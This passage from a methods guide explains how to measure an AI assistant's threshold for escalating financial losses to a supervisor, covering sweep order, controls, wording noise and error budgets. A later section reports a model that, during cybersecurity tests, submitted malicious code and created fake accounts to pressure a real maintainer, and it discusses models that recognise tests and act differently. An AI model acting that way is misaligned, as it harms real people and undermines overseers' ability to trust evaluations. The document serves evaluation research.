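| $10,000 | 97% | 93% | 99% |
| **50% point (x)** | **3.0** | **3.4** | **2.7** |

The hysteresis is 3.4 − 2.7 = 0.7. In dollars, that is a factor of 10^0.7, or about five, with a threshold of roughly 2,500 dollars on the way up and 500 on the way down. A supervisor who knew only the fresh threshold would mispredict the assistant in both directions. If losses grew gradually within one session, the assistant would usually not report a loss of 1,000 dollars, and after reporting a large loss it would report many small ones.

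The gap of 0.7 is smaller than the distance of 0.9 between the two midpoints because an assistant that happens to escalate early in a rising sweep becomes more likely to escalate the next case too, which lowers the rising threshold. In a falling sweep, an assistant that happens to stop escalating early becomes less likely to escalate the next case, which raises the falling threshold.

With 20 conversations in each direction, the 95% interval for the gap is about 0.42 to 0.98, or a factor of 2.6 to 9.5. Treating the nine responses in a conversation as independent would give 0.48 to 0.92, which is too narrow because each response influences the next. The tester can avoid this with a bootstrap that resamples whole conversations instead of single responses and refits both curves each time.

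Varying the cases also helps more than repeating them. In Jordan's experiment, the effect varied mostly between requests, so going from one repeat to ten on all 60 requests only narrowed the margin of error for Opus 5 from 12.9 points to 8.6.

### Controls

A gap between rising and falling sweeps shows that history affects the model's responses, but doesn't show which part of that history is responsible. The model might be repeating its own earlier responses or comparing each amount with the ones before. The following controls help distinguish these explanations.

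| Control | What changes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral turns | Routine tasks replace the earlier cases | Whether any conversation of that length has the same effect |
| Shuffled order | The same cases run in random order | Whether a steady rise or fall matters |
| Replies removed | The earlier cases stay, without the model's responses | Whether the cases alone have an effect |
| Replies replaced | The earlier cases stay, with responses the tester chose | Whether the model repeats its own responses |

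**Neutral turns.** To test whether a model responds differently to 1,000 dollars when it is the fifth case, the tester can put four routine tasks before it, such as reformatting invoices, and compare the response with one from a fresh conversation. Neutral turns can sometimes change the response too. In Shnaidman's experiments, they changed the probability of the wrong answer by less than one percentage point on average, but Jordan's harmless questions reduced compliance on every model. The tester therefore has to run this control on the model being tested.

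*MedPRESS* (2026) tests whether a chatbot will agree with unsafe medical claims when a simulated patient pressures it. The test normally applies four kinds of pressure in a fixed order. Shuffling them reduced unsafe agreement in five of six models and increased it slightly in the sixth. Most models still failed often, so the fixed order affected the failure rate but did not create the problem.

Shuffled conversations also allow an estimate of how much the last response matters. The tester adds one term to the logistic curve:

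P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − a + k·r)/b))

Here r is 1 if the model escalated the previous case and −1 if it didn't, and k measures the persistence. For the assistant in the worked example, a is 3.05 and k is 0.45. The previous response depends on how severe the previous case was, so the tester should add that severity as another term. Otherwise k will also include any effect of the severity itself.

To remove the model's earlier replies, the tester lists the earlier cases as background and asks for a response only to the last one. *Hysteresis in Audiovisual Synchrony Perception* used a similar design with people, who watched a whole series of flashes and sounds but judged only the last pair. In some of its experiments, they didn't know in advance which pair would be last. If the gap between rising and falling series remains without the earlier replies, the earlier amounts at least partly cause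 it.

Replacing the model's replies is the strongest control, because it changes only what the model appears to have done. Armstrong asked 22 open models a yes-or-no question such as "Is chess a sport?", inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer, and then asked a different question about the same topic. The two conversations differed by a single token (a word or piece of a word), so any difference in the second answer had to come from the inserted one.

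The inserted answer sometimes pulled the second answer toward it and sometimes pushed it away, depending on the questions and the model's training. In one Qwen model, a new system prompt alone reversed the internal mechanism involved. A hysteresis measurement therefore applies only to the system prompt used in the test.

In the worked example, the tester could run the first four cases of a rising sweep and then give the assistant the 1,000-dollar case. The assistant escalates that case 16% of the time if all four earlier replies are non-escalations, and 79% of the time if the tester replaces those replies with escalations and keeps every amount the same. The replacements should be real replies from other runs, and any messages in the assistant's sent-mail folder have to match them.

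*Spatial Frequency Integration During Active Perception* points out that habituation can hide a change in people's perception. Replacing a model's earlier replies can show that one of them caused the next response, but not whether the model also judged the new case differently.

### Conversation length, running totals and signs of a test

Even with no persistence, a model's threshold may drift as a conversation gets longer. Suppose the original invented assistant's threshold drops by 0.05, or about 11%, with every turn. On a ladder from $10 to $100,000, rising and falling sweeps both reach the threshold near the middle of the conversation, so their 50% points are almost equal, at about $660 and $600. The drift shows up mainly as a difference between these points and the fresh threshold.

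On a ladder from 100 to 1,000,000 dollars, a rising sweep reaches the threshold earlier in the conversation than a falling sweep does. If the threshold drifts during the conversation, the 50% points can be about 810 dollars for the rising sweep and 460 dollars for the falling one, a gap of 0.24 log10 units that looks like persistence. Centering the ladder on the fresh threshold removes most of this error, and the neutral-turn control can detect the drift directly.

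Comparing long conversations with short ones is not enough to establish drift. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of crisis support, found lower scores on multi-turn tasks than on single-turn ones (0.685 against 0.742), but the multi-turn tasks may have been harder or scored more strictly. An attempt to measure the decline turn by turn failed because clinicians hardly agreed on labels for individual turns, with a kappa of about 0.03, compared with 0.64 for the final turn. Hysteresis sweeps also need a label at every turn, so a tester without a message log should check agreement at each position in the conversation.

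Running totals can also produce what looks like persistence. If all the cases concern the same company, an assistant that reaches the 1,000-dollar case has already seen about 460 dollars go missing in a rising sweep, or about 145,000 dollars in a falling one. It would be right to treat these situations differently, so each case is set at a different company. An operator whose assistant will handle only one company's accounts may also want to measure the effect of the total, but separately.

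Finally, the model may recognize that it is being tested. Real accounts rarely contain losses of exactly $10, $32, $100 and $316 in a row, and a model that recognizes the pattern may predict the next case or behave as the tester seems to want. Irregular amounts, such as $294 and $1,070, and routine tasks between cases make the pattern less obvious. If these changes shrink the gap while the order of severity stays the same, recognition of the pattern may have caused part of it. However, the routine tasks could also shrink the gap by separating the cases and so weakening ordinary persistence.

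The tester should also search the replies, and any available written reasoning from the model, for remarks about a test or a series. Finding none is only weak reassurance. In Jordan's main experiment, none of the 5,400 replies that followed a related large request mentioned a persuasion tactic, but a model can respond to a pattern without writing about it.

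## Wording noise and the reliability of the estimate

A fresh conversation removes the influence of earlier cases, but the model still responds to the wording of the current one. The invented office assistant might read that 1,000 dollars "is missing from the travel account" or that the account "is off by 1,000 dollars", or it might see only two totals that differ by that amount. It may escalate one version more often than another, so each version can have its own threshold.

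Using one phrasing throughout keeps wording from affecting comparisons between levels of severity, but the result is the threshold for that phrasing only. Another tester with an equally sensible phrasing could get a very different answer. It is better to test several and treat them as a sample of the possible phrasings.

### Ten phrasings or one

Suppose the invented assistant's thresholds vary across phrasings with a standard deviation of 0.4 around an average of x = 3. About two thirds of phrasings then have thresholds between 400 and 2,500 dollars. If the tester uses m phrasings and N trials in total, the standard error of the average threshold is

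√(0.4²/m + 1/(2.78 × N))

The first term is the error from wording and the second is sampling error. The 2.78 is the information from one trial at the threshold, so the second term gives the sampling error in the best case.

| Plan | Wording error | Sampling error | Total | As a factor in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 trials on one phrasing | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 20 trials on each of 10 phrasings | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 1.4 |
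| 10 trials on each of 20 phrasings | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 1.3 |

More trials on a single phrasing cannot bring the error below 0.40. Even with ten phrasings, doubling the trials to 400 hardly changes the total error. In Jordan's refusal experiment, too, adding requests improved precision more than adding repeats did.

The tester also has to estimate the variation between phrasings from only ten of them, so the 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96. For the invented assistant, the interval is 500 to 2,000 dollars.

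One phrasing is enough if the assistant will only ever receive one. If the operator's software inserts every shortfall into the same template, the tester should use that template, which removes the wording error until someone edits the template.

### Why pooling flattens the curve

The obvious way to analyze ten phrasings is to fit one curve to all 200 trials, but that curve will be too flat. At 1,000 dollars some phrasings are already well past their thresholds and others are well short of them, so the combined rate climbs more slowly than the rate for any single phrasing. If b is the true spread and τ is the standard deviation across phrasings, the apparent spread is about

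√(b² + 3τ²/π²) = √(0.3² + 3 × 0.4²/π²) = 0.37

The pooled curve rises from 10% to 90% between about $150 and $6,600, instead of between $220 and $4,560. The error is worse for a model that switches abruptly, as many of those tested by Dong and colleagues did. An assistant that always switches at one exact amount for each phrasing would appear to have a spread of 0.22 instead of zero, and a supervisor would mistake its sensitivity to wording for indecision.

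Pooling also makes the threshold estimate look more precise than it is. The fitting program treats the 200 trials as independent and reports a standard error of about 0.05, but the real one is 0.13.

A mixed-effects model avoids both problems by giving each phrasing j its own shift, uⱼ:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − a − uⱼ)/b))

The model assumes that the shifts are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The program estimates a, b and τ together. Standard packages report an intercept and a slope instead, so the tester has to convert: a is the negative of the intercept divided by the slope, b is 1 divided by the slope, and τ is the standard deviation of the intercepts divided by the slope. Ten phrasings give only a rough estimate of τ. Even with unlimited trials on each phrasing, an estimate of 0.4 would have a 95% interval of about 0.28 to 0.73.

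The pooled curve is still useful for predicting how often the assistant will escalate overall when many people describe losses to it in their own words.

In their contrast study, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues wrote 25 versions of a question about whether an image contained a pattern. Ten replaced the word "pattern", ten changed the word for visibility, and five changed the sentence structure. They fitted a separate Weibull curve for each version at each fineness of pattern instead of pooling the versions. InternVL2.5 models changed their answers most with the wording, while LLaVA-1.5-7B was steadier. Steadiness alone isn't necessarily good, because a model that said yes to every image would be perfectly steady.

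Two details of their method would cause problems in an escalation test. Their Weibull curve always starts at zero, so it can't represent a phrasing that leads a model to see patterns in blank images. They also averaged sensitivity, the inverse of the threshold, which gives the lowest thresholds the most weight. For two phrasings with thresholds of 100 and 10,000 dollars, averaging sensitivity gives a threshold of about 200 dollars, while averaging on the log scale gives 1,000.

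### What a "yes" can mean

Some tests ask a model for a verdict instead of watching what it does. Suppose the tester asks the invented assistant, "Should this go to a supervisor? Answer yes or no." Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates four things that could produce a "yes":

| Component | Why the assistant says "yes" | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | It judges the loss serious enough | Average over all the versions below |
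| Position | It favors the option that comes first | Swap the order of "yes" and "no" |
| Word | It favors the word "yes" | Reverse the question, so that "no" means escalate |
| Verdict | It favors the affirmative answer under any label | Replace "yes" and "no" with A and B, and vary which means which |

Huang tested ten models in 23 configurations on 20 moral dilemmas, running 1.35 million trials. Every configuration had at least one clear bias. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 when Huang reversed the question. Of that, −0.70 was a pull toward the word "no" and −0.21 a pull toward the option listed last. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, looked almost unbiased on the same test, at −0.08, but with neutral labels its pull toward the affirmative verdict was +0.42. Reversing the question is therefore a useful check but can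 miss a large bias.

Huang also fitted a logistic curve in which the form of the question shifts the midpoint by m and s sets the spread. If one form of the question moved the invented assistant's threshold by 0.2 and the reversed form moved it by 0.2 in the opposite direction, the escalation rates would be 66% and 34% at 1,000 dollars, but only 7% and 2% at 100 dollars. Such a bias is easy to overlook because a set of clear-cut cases would hardly reveal it, but a staircase concentrates its trials where the bias is largest.

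The decomposition itself depends on wording. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of changing only its verb, Luna's +0.42 fell to +0.13, no longer distinguishable from zero. Dropping the answer options worked best. The models stated their decisions in free text, and a second model classified them. Two judges from different families agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored. An agent test that checks whether a message reached the supervisor also avoids answer options.

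### Random seeds and temperature

Even with identical wording, a model may respond differently each time. This variation depends on the temperature, which sets how random the choice of each word is, and the seed, a number that starts the random generator. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, the response's label (refusal, partial answer or full answer) changed between runs for 18% to 28% of the requests.

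| Temperature | Requests whose label changed between seeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5–12% |
| 0.3 | 10–18% |
| 0.7 | 11–20% |
| 1.0 | 13–24% |

A temperature of zero should remove randomness, but small differences in how graphics chips do arithmetic can still change a reply. For one model, Larsen traced at least 9 of 81 changes at temperature zero to the judge alone.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run at temperature 1 matched the majority label 90% of the time, but most of Larsen's requests were plainly harmful and the models refused them consistently. The label changes clustered in ambiguous areas. 89% of requests that seemed to involve copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A psychometric function predicts this pattern. Over five runs, the invented assistant would give mixed responses to about 16% of 100-dollar cases and 94% of 1,000-dollar cases. An escalation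 test therefore has much more of this noise than a benchmark does, but the test's sampling error already includes it.

Testing at temperature zero would make each phrasing's curve close to a vertical step, but the steps would still fall at different amounts. It could also give the wrong spread for an assistant deployed at a higher temperature, so the tester should use the operator's settings. Temperature alone doesn't determine the spread, since Huang ran every model at temperature 1 and found values of s from 0.03 to 0.95.

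### Test-retest correlation and the standard error

Reliability means repeatability, or how closely a second run of the procedure would match the first. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, define it as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models:

reliability = variance of true thresholds / (variance of true thresholds + error variance)

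One way to estimate it is to measure a group of models twice and correlate the two sets of thresholds. This test-retest correlation depends heavily on which models are in the group. Here are two invented groups measured with the same procedure:

| | Group with varied thresholds | Group with similar thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true thresholds | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Error of each measurement | 0.13 | 0.13 |
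| Expected test-retest correlation | 0.94 | 0.37 |

The procedure is equally precise in both groups. The correlation is low in the second because the models hardly differ, so small errors are enough to reorder them. The standard error of measurement removes this dependence:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of measured thresholds × √(1 − reliability)

It is 0.13 for both groups, and a supervisor can use it directly because it is in log10 dollars. A correlation is also unaffected by any change that all the models share, such as a doubling of every threshold between the two runs.

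Retesting shows only the errors that differ between the two runs. If the tester repeats 200 trials on the same single phrasing, the two estimates will typically differ by about 0.06, or 15% in dollars. Despite this close agreement, both can be wrong by a factor of 2.5 for phrasings in general.

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven psychological questionnaires to nine models, five times each in Chinese and in English. Answers varied much less between repeated runs of one model than between different models, and a classifier could usually identify the model from its answers. Those repeats all used the same instructions. Shao and colleagues also tried a second version of the instructions, but they ran the first in April 2026 and the second in June, so, as they acknowledge, any difference could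 come from the wording or from changes in the models. A tester can separate these two causes by running every phrasing on every date.

Their rule for retries would also be risky in an escalation test. They resubmitted an item up to four times if the model refused or gave an unusable answer, and kept the first valid answer. Under this rule, an assistant that refused half the time would appear to refuse only about 3% of the time. Only technical failures, such as a lost connection, should lead to a retry.

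### Finding the source of the variation

Test-retest correlation shows how much results vary but not why. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variation among its sources. In the first stage, called the generalizability study, the tester runs every model on every phrasing, scores the replies with every judge, and estimates how much variance each source adds. In the second stage, called the decision study, the tester uses those variances to calculate the error of possible future tests, such as one with twice as many phrasings or one with a second judge.

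The analysis also separates shifts that all models share from shifts that are specific to one model. Suppose that the variance of 0.16 across phrasings consists of 0.09 that affects every model alike, because some phrasings simply sound more alarming, and 0.07 that differs between models. If two assistants see the same ten phrasings, the shared part cancels out of the comparison, and the standard error of the difference is

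√(2 × (0.07/10 + 0.0018)) = 0.13

The sampling variance of 200 trials is 0.0018. With a different set of phrasings for each assistant, the standard error would be 0.19. Using the same phrasings for both narrows the interval by about 30% without adding trials.

Huang found that when models rated each dilemma on a numerical scale, one randomly chosen form of the question preserved the order of the dilemmas well, with generalizability between 0.79 and 0.97 (1 is perfect). Biases were much larger with yes-or-no questions. Changing the answer format may therefore help more than adding phrasings.

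### Changes behind an unchanged name

Huang compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026 to see how much a model can change while its name stays the same. Both tests used the same identifier, which Anthropic documents as a fixed set of weights. One measure of order effects roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while the effect of reversing the question stayed at −0.273. The model also stopped producing visible reasoning at its low-effort setting and began refusing two dilemmas about veterinary care. Huang could not tell what caused the changes, but the request-handling software around the weights is one possibility. A tester who tracked only the effect of reversing the question would have missed the other changes.

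Answers can also vary between dates without drift. When Huang sent GPT-5.6 Luna the same prompts again after 3 to 14 days, 85.6% of the answers matched, but the average stance moved by only 0.001. Luna's answers to close cases were random on both dates, and the randomness averaged out. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 97.5% of answers matched after four weeks, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 98.8% matched after two weeks.

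To check for drift, the tester should therefore repeat cases near the threshold. If the invented assistant's threshold rose by 0.2, its escalation rate at 1,000 dollars would drop from 50% to 34%. A hundred trials at that amount on each of two dates would usually reveal the change, but the same number at 100,000 dollars would not.

### An error budget

If the errors from every source are independent, the tester can add their squares to get the square of the total error. The figures below are invented and assume ten phrasings with 20 trials each.

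| Source | Standard error | Share of total variance | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.04 | 6% | Curve fit |
| Wording | 0.13 | 56% | Mixed-effects model |
| Judge | 0.06 | 13% | Refit with labels from people or a second judge |
| Order | 0.03 | 3% | Repeat in a new random order |
| Date | 0.08 | 22% | Repeat the full test in different weeks |
| **Total** | **0.17** | **100%** | |

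A standard error of 0.17 corresponds to a factor of about 1.5, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 465 to 2,150 dollars. With sampling error alone, the interval would be 830 to 1,210 dollars. Running more trials could remove at most 6% of the variance, while using twenty phrasings instead of ten would remove 28%.

The error from trial order is small because each trial runs in a fresh conversation. If the assistant will handle many cases in one conversation, the tester should measure hysteresis and report separate thresholds for rising and falling severity. Averaging the two thresholds into one figure with a wide margin would hide a predictable effect.

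The budget covers only errors that vary. A judge model that misses 40% of escalations will miss them every time, so the results will be repeatable but wrong. Truong and Koyejo make the same point about judges that favor longer answers. Two judges can also share a bias, in which case their agreement proves little. The judge's row in the budget therefore assumes that the tester has already corrected the labels against human ones.

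### Testing the procedure on a known threshold

Nobody knows the true threshold of a commercial model, so nobody can check an estimate of it directly. One proposal is to run the whole procedure first on a system whose threshold is fixed by design. Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents*, built a suitable one for another purpose. Their agent monitors simulated hospital patients and calculates a pressure to escalate, E, from six warning signs. A language model writes the clinical notes but does not make the decision. Combining the published formulas for the version without memory gives the amount that each sign adds to E:

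| Warning sign | Adds to E |
|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 0.28 |
| Low oxygen | 0.24 |
| Fast breathing | 0.16 |
| Fever | 0.12 |
| Abnormal mental state | 0.08 |
| Low urine output | 0.08 |

The agent escalates when E reaches 0.6. Low blood pressure, fast breathing and fever add up to 0.56, so it doesn't escalate. Low blood pressure, low oxygen and an abnormal mental state add up to exactly 0.60, so it does. No combination gives a sum between these values, so a correct procedure should put the threshold between 0.56 and 0.60. Computer rounding could put the second sum just below 0.60, so the tester should check that case by hand.

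This agent is completely predictable, which makes the test too easy. To imitate a language model, the tester can add random noise with a known spread to E, and a fixed shift for each of ten made-up phrasings. The mixed-effects model should then recover the spread and the variation between phrasings. If the tester repeats this 100 times, the 95% interval should contain the true threshold about 95 times. The clinical notes can test the judge too, because the tester knows which action each note describes.

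Other versions of the agent have a memory and can be used to test the hysteresis protocol. In one of them, E moves only 30% of the way toward its new value at each step. Suppose the tester runs this version up through patients at 0.28, 0.40, 0.44, 0.52, 0.56, 0.60, 0.64, 0.68 and 0.80, and then back down. By calculation, it first escalates at 0.80 on the way up and last escalates at 0.52 on the way down. The midpoints give thresholds of 0.74 and 0.48, so the protocol should find a gap of about 0.26.

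The expected answers should come from the paper's formulas rather than its description of them. Subaharan and colleagues write that their most complex version responds faster when a patient gets worse than when the patient improves. As printed, its formula uses the faster rate whenever stability, urgency or reserve falls. Stability falls as a patient gets worse, but urgency falls as the patient improves, so the faster rate usually applies in both directions.

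Passing these checks would show that the ladder, the software and the statistics work together, but not that a real language model has a stable threshold.

### From the test to actual use

A model may also behave differently at work than in a test because it recognizes the test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) discovered that models had acted against real people during cybersecurity tests in which it had deliberately left internet access on. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs.

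Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then replayed the scenario in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

These results concern attacks rather than escalations, but they affect how to run an escalation test. Adding "this is a real case" to the prompt may not help if the model still wrongly concludes that the case is simulated. A tester also cannot rely on asking a model whether it would report a loss, because its answer may not match what it does.

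Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. By the same logic, an assistant that ignores a missing 100,000 dollars has failed, whatever it wrote about being in a test. Good behavior is harder to interpret, because a model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains the improvement. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed sabotage by four frontier models acting as coding assistants in an AI lab. They also examined whether the models could distinguish tests from real use.

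Splitting the trials by whether the model mentioned a test can mislead, because the two groups would probably also differ in severity. A missing 100,000 dollars probably looks more artificial than a missing 100 dollars.

Comparing the test with real use is more convincing. Suppose the invented assistant's records contain 50 real cases of about 316 dollars, each in different words. The pooled curve, with its spread of 0.37, predicts about 10 escalations. If the assistant actually escalated 20, either the test threshold is too high for real work or the real cases contain something the ladder left out. This comparison needs a log of the cases the assistant did not escalate, and many operators may not keep one.

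### What a report should state

Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *R.U.Psycho?*, built a tool for giving questionnaires to language models in which one file records the models, prompts, settings and questions. Publishing a similar file with a threshold would cover much of this list:

- The exact model identifier, the provider, the dates of testing, and the temperature and other settings, including how much reasoning the model actually produced. Huang found that low-effort settings often produced none.
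- The system prompt, the tools available, and whether each trial ran in a fresh conversation with files and mailboxes reset.
- Every case and phrasing, the unit of severity, and the result of any independent check on the order of the cases.
- The test levels and number of trials, or the staircase's starting level, step size, stopping rule and target probability.
- The definition of escalation, the treatment of partial replies and retries, and the judge's error rates at both ends of the ladder and near the threshold.
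- The number of trials and escalations at each level for each phrasing, so that others can refit the data.
- The type of curve, any limits on the floor rate and ceiling error, and the result of a check on the fit.
- The threshold with a 95% interval from the full error budget (or the escalation rate at the top level, if the curve never reaches 50%), the spread within a phrasing, the variation across phrasings, and d' and c with the levels behind them.
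- Any signs that the model recognized the test, and any comparison with real use.

### When two thresholds are different

Truong and Koyejo suggest that two models may not be meaningfully different if their scores are within two standard errors of measurement. This is a sensible warning, but it is too weak as a test for a difference because both scores contain error. The scores of two identical models would differ by more than two standard errors in about 16% of comparisons.

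A stricter rule is to call two thresholds different only if the 95% interval for their difference excludes zero. This rule requires testing both models on the same phrasings, on the same dates and with the same judge. The tester subtracts one model's threshold from the other's for each phrasing, then averages the differences. The standard error of this average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of phrasings.

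Suppose two assistants differ by 0.35 on average over ten phrasings, with a standard deviation of 0.42. The standard error is 0.42/√10 = 0.13, and the interval is 0.35 ± 2.26 × 0.13, or about 0.05 to 0.65. The second assistant's threshold is therefore higher, by a factor between 1.1 and 4.5. With this much variation, ten phrasings can establish a difference only if the measured thresholds differ by at least a factor of two. With 20 phrasings and 20 trials on each, a factor of about 1.6 would be enough.

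The dates and the judge can still affect one model more than the other. If repeated tests show this, the tester should add the resulting variance before calculating the interval. Comparing many models also calls for a stricter standard. Eight models make 28 pairs, and if all eight were identical, one or two pairs would appear different by chance.

To claim that two thresholds are equal, the tester has to choose the largest difference that would not matter in practice, such as a factor of 1.5, and show that the whole interval for the difference lies within that limit. It is not enough for the interval to include zero.
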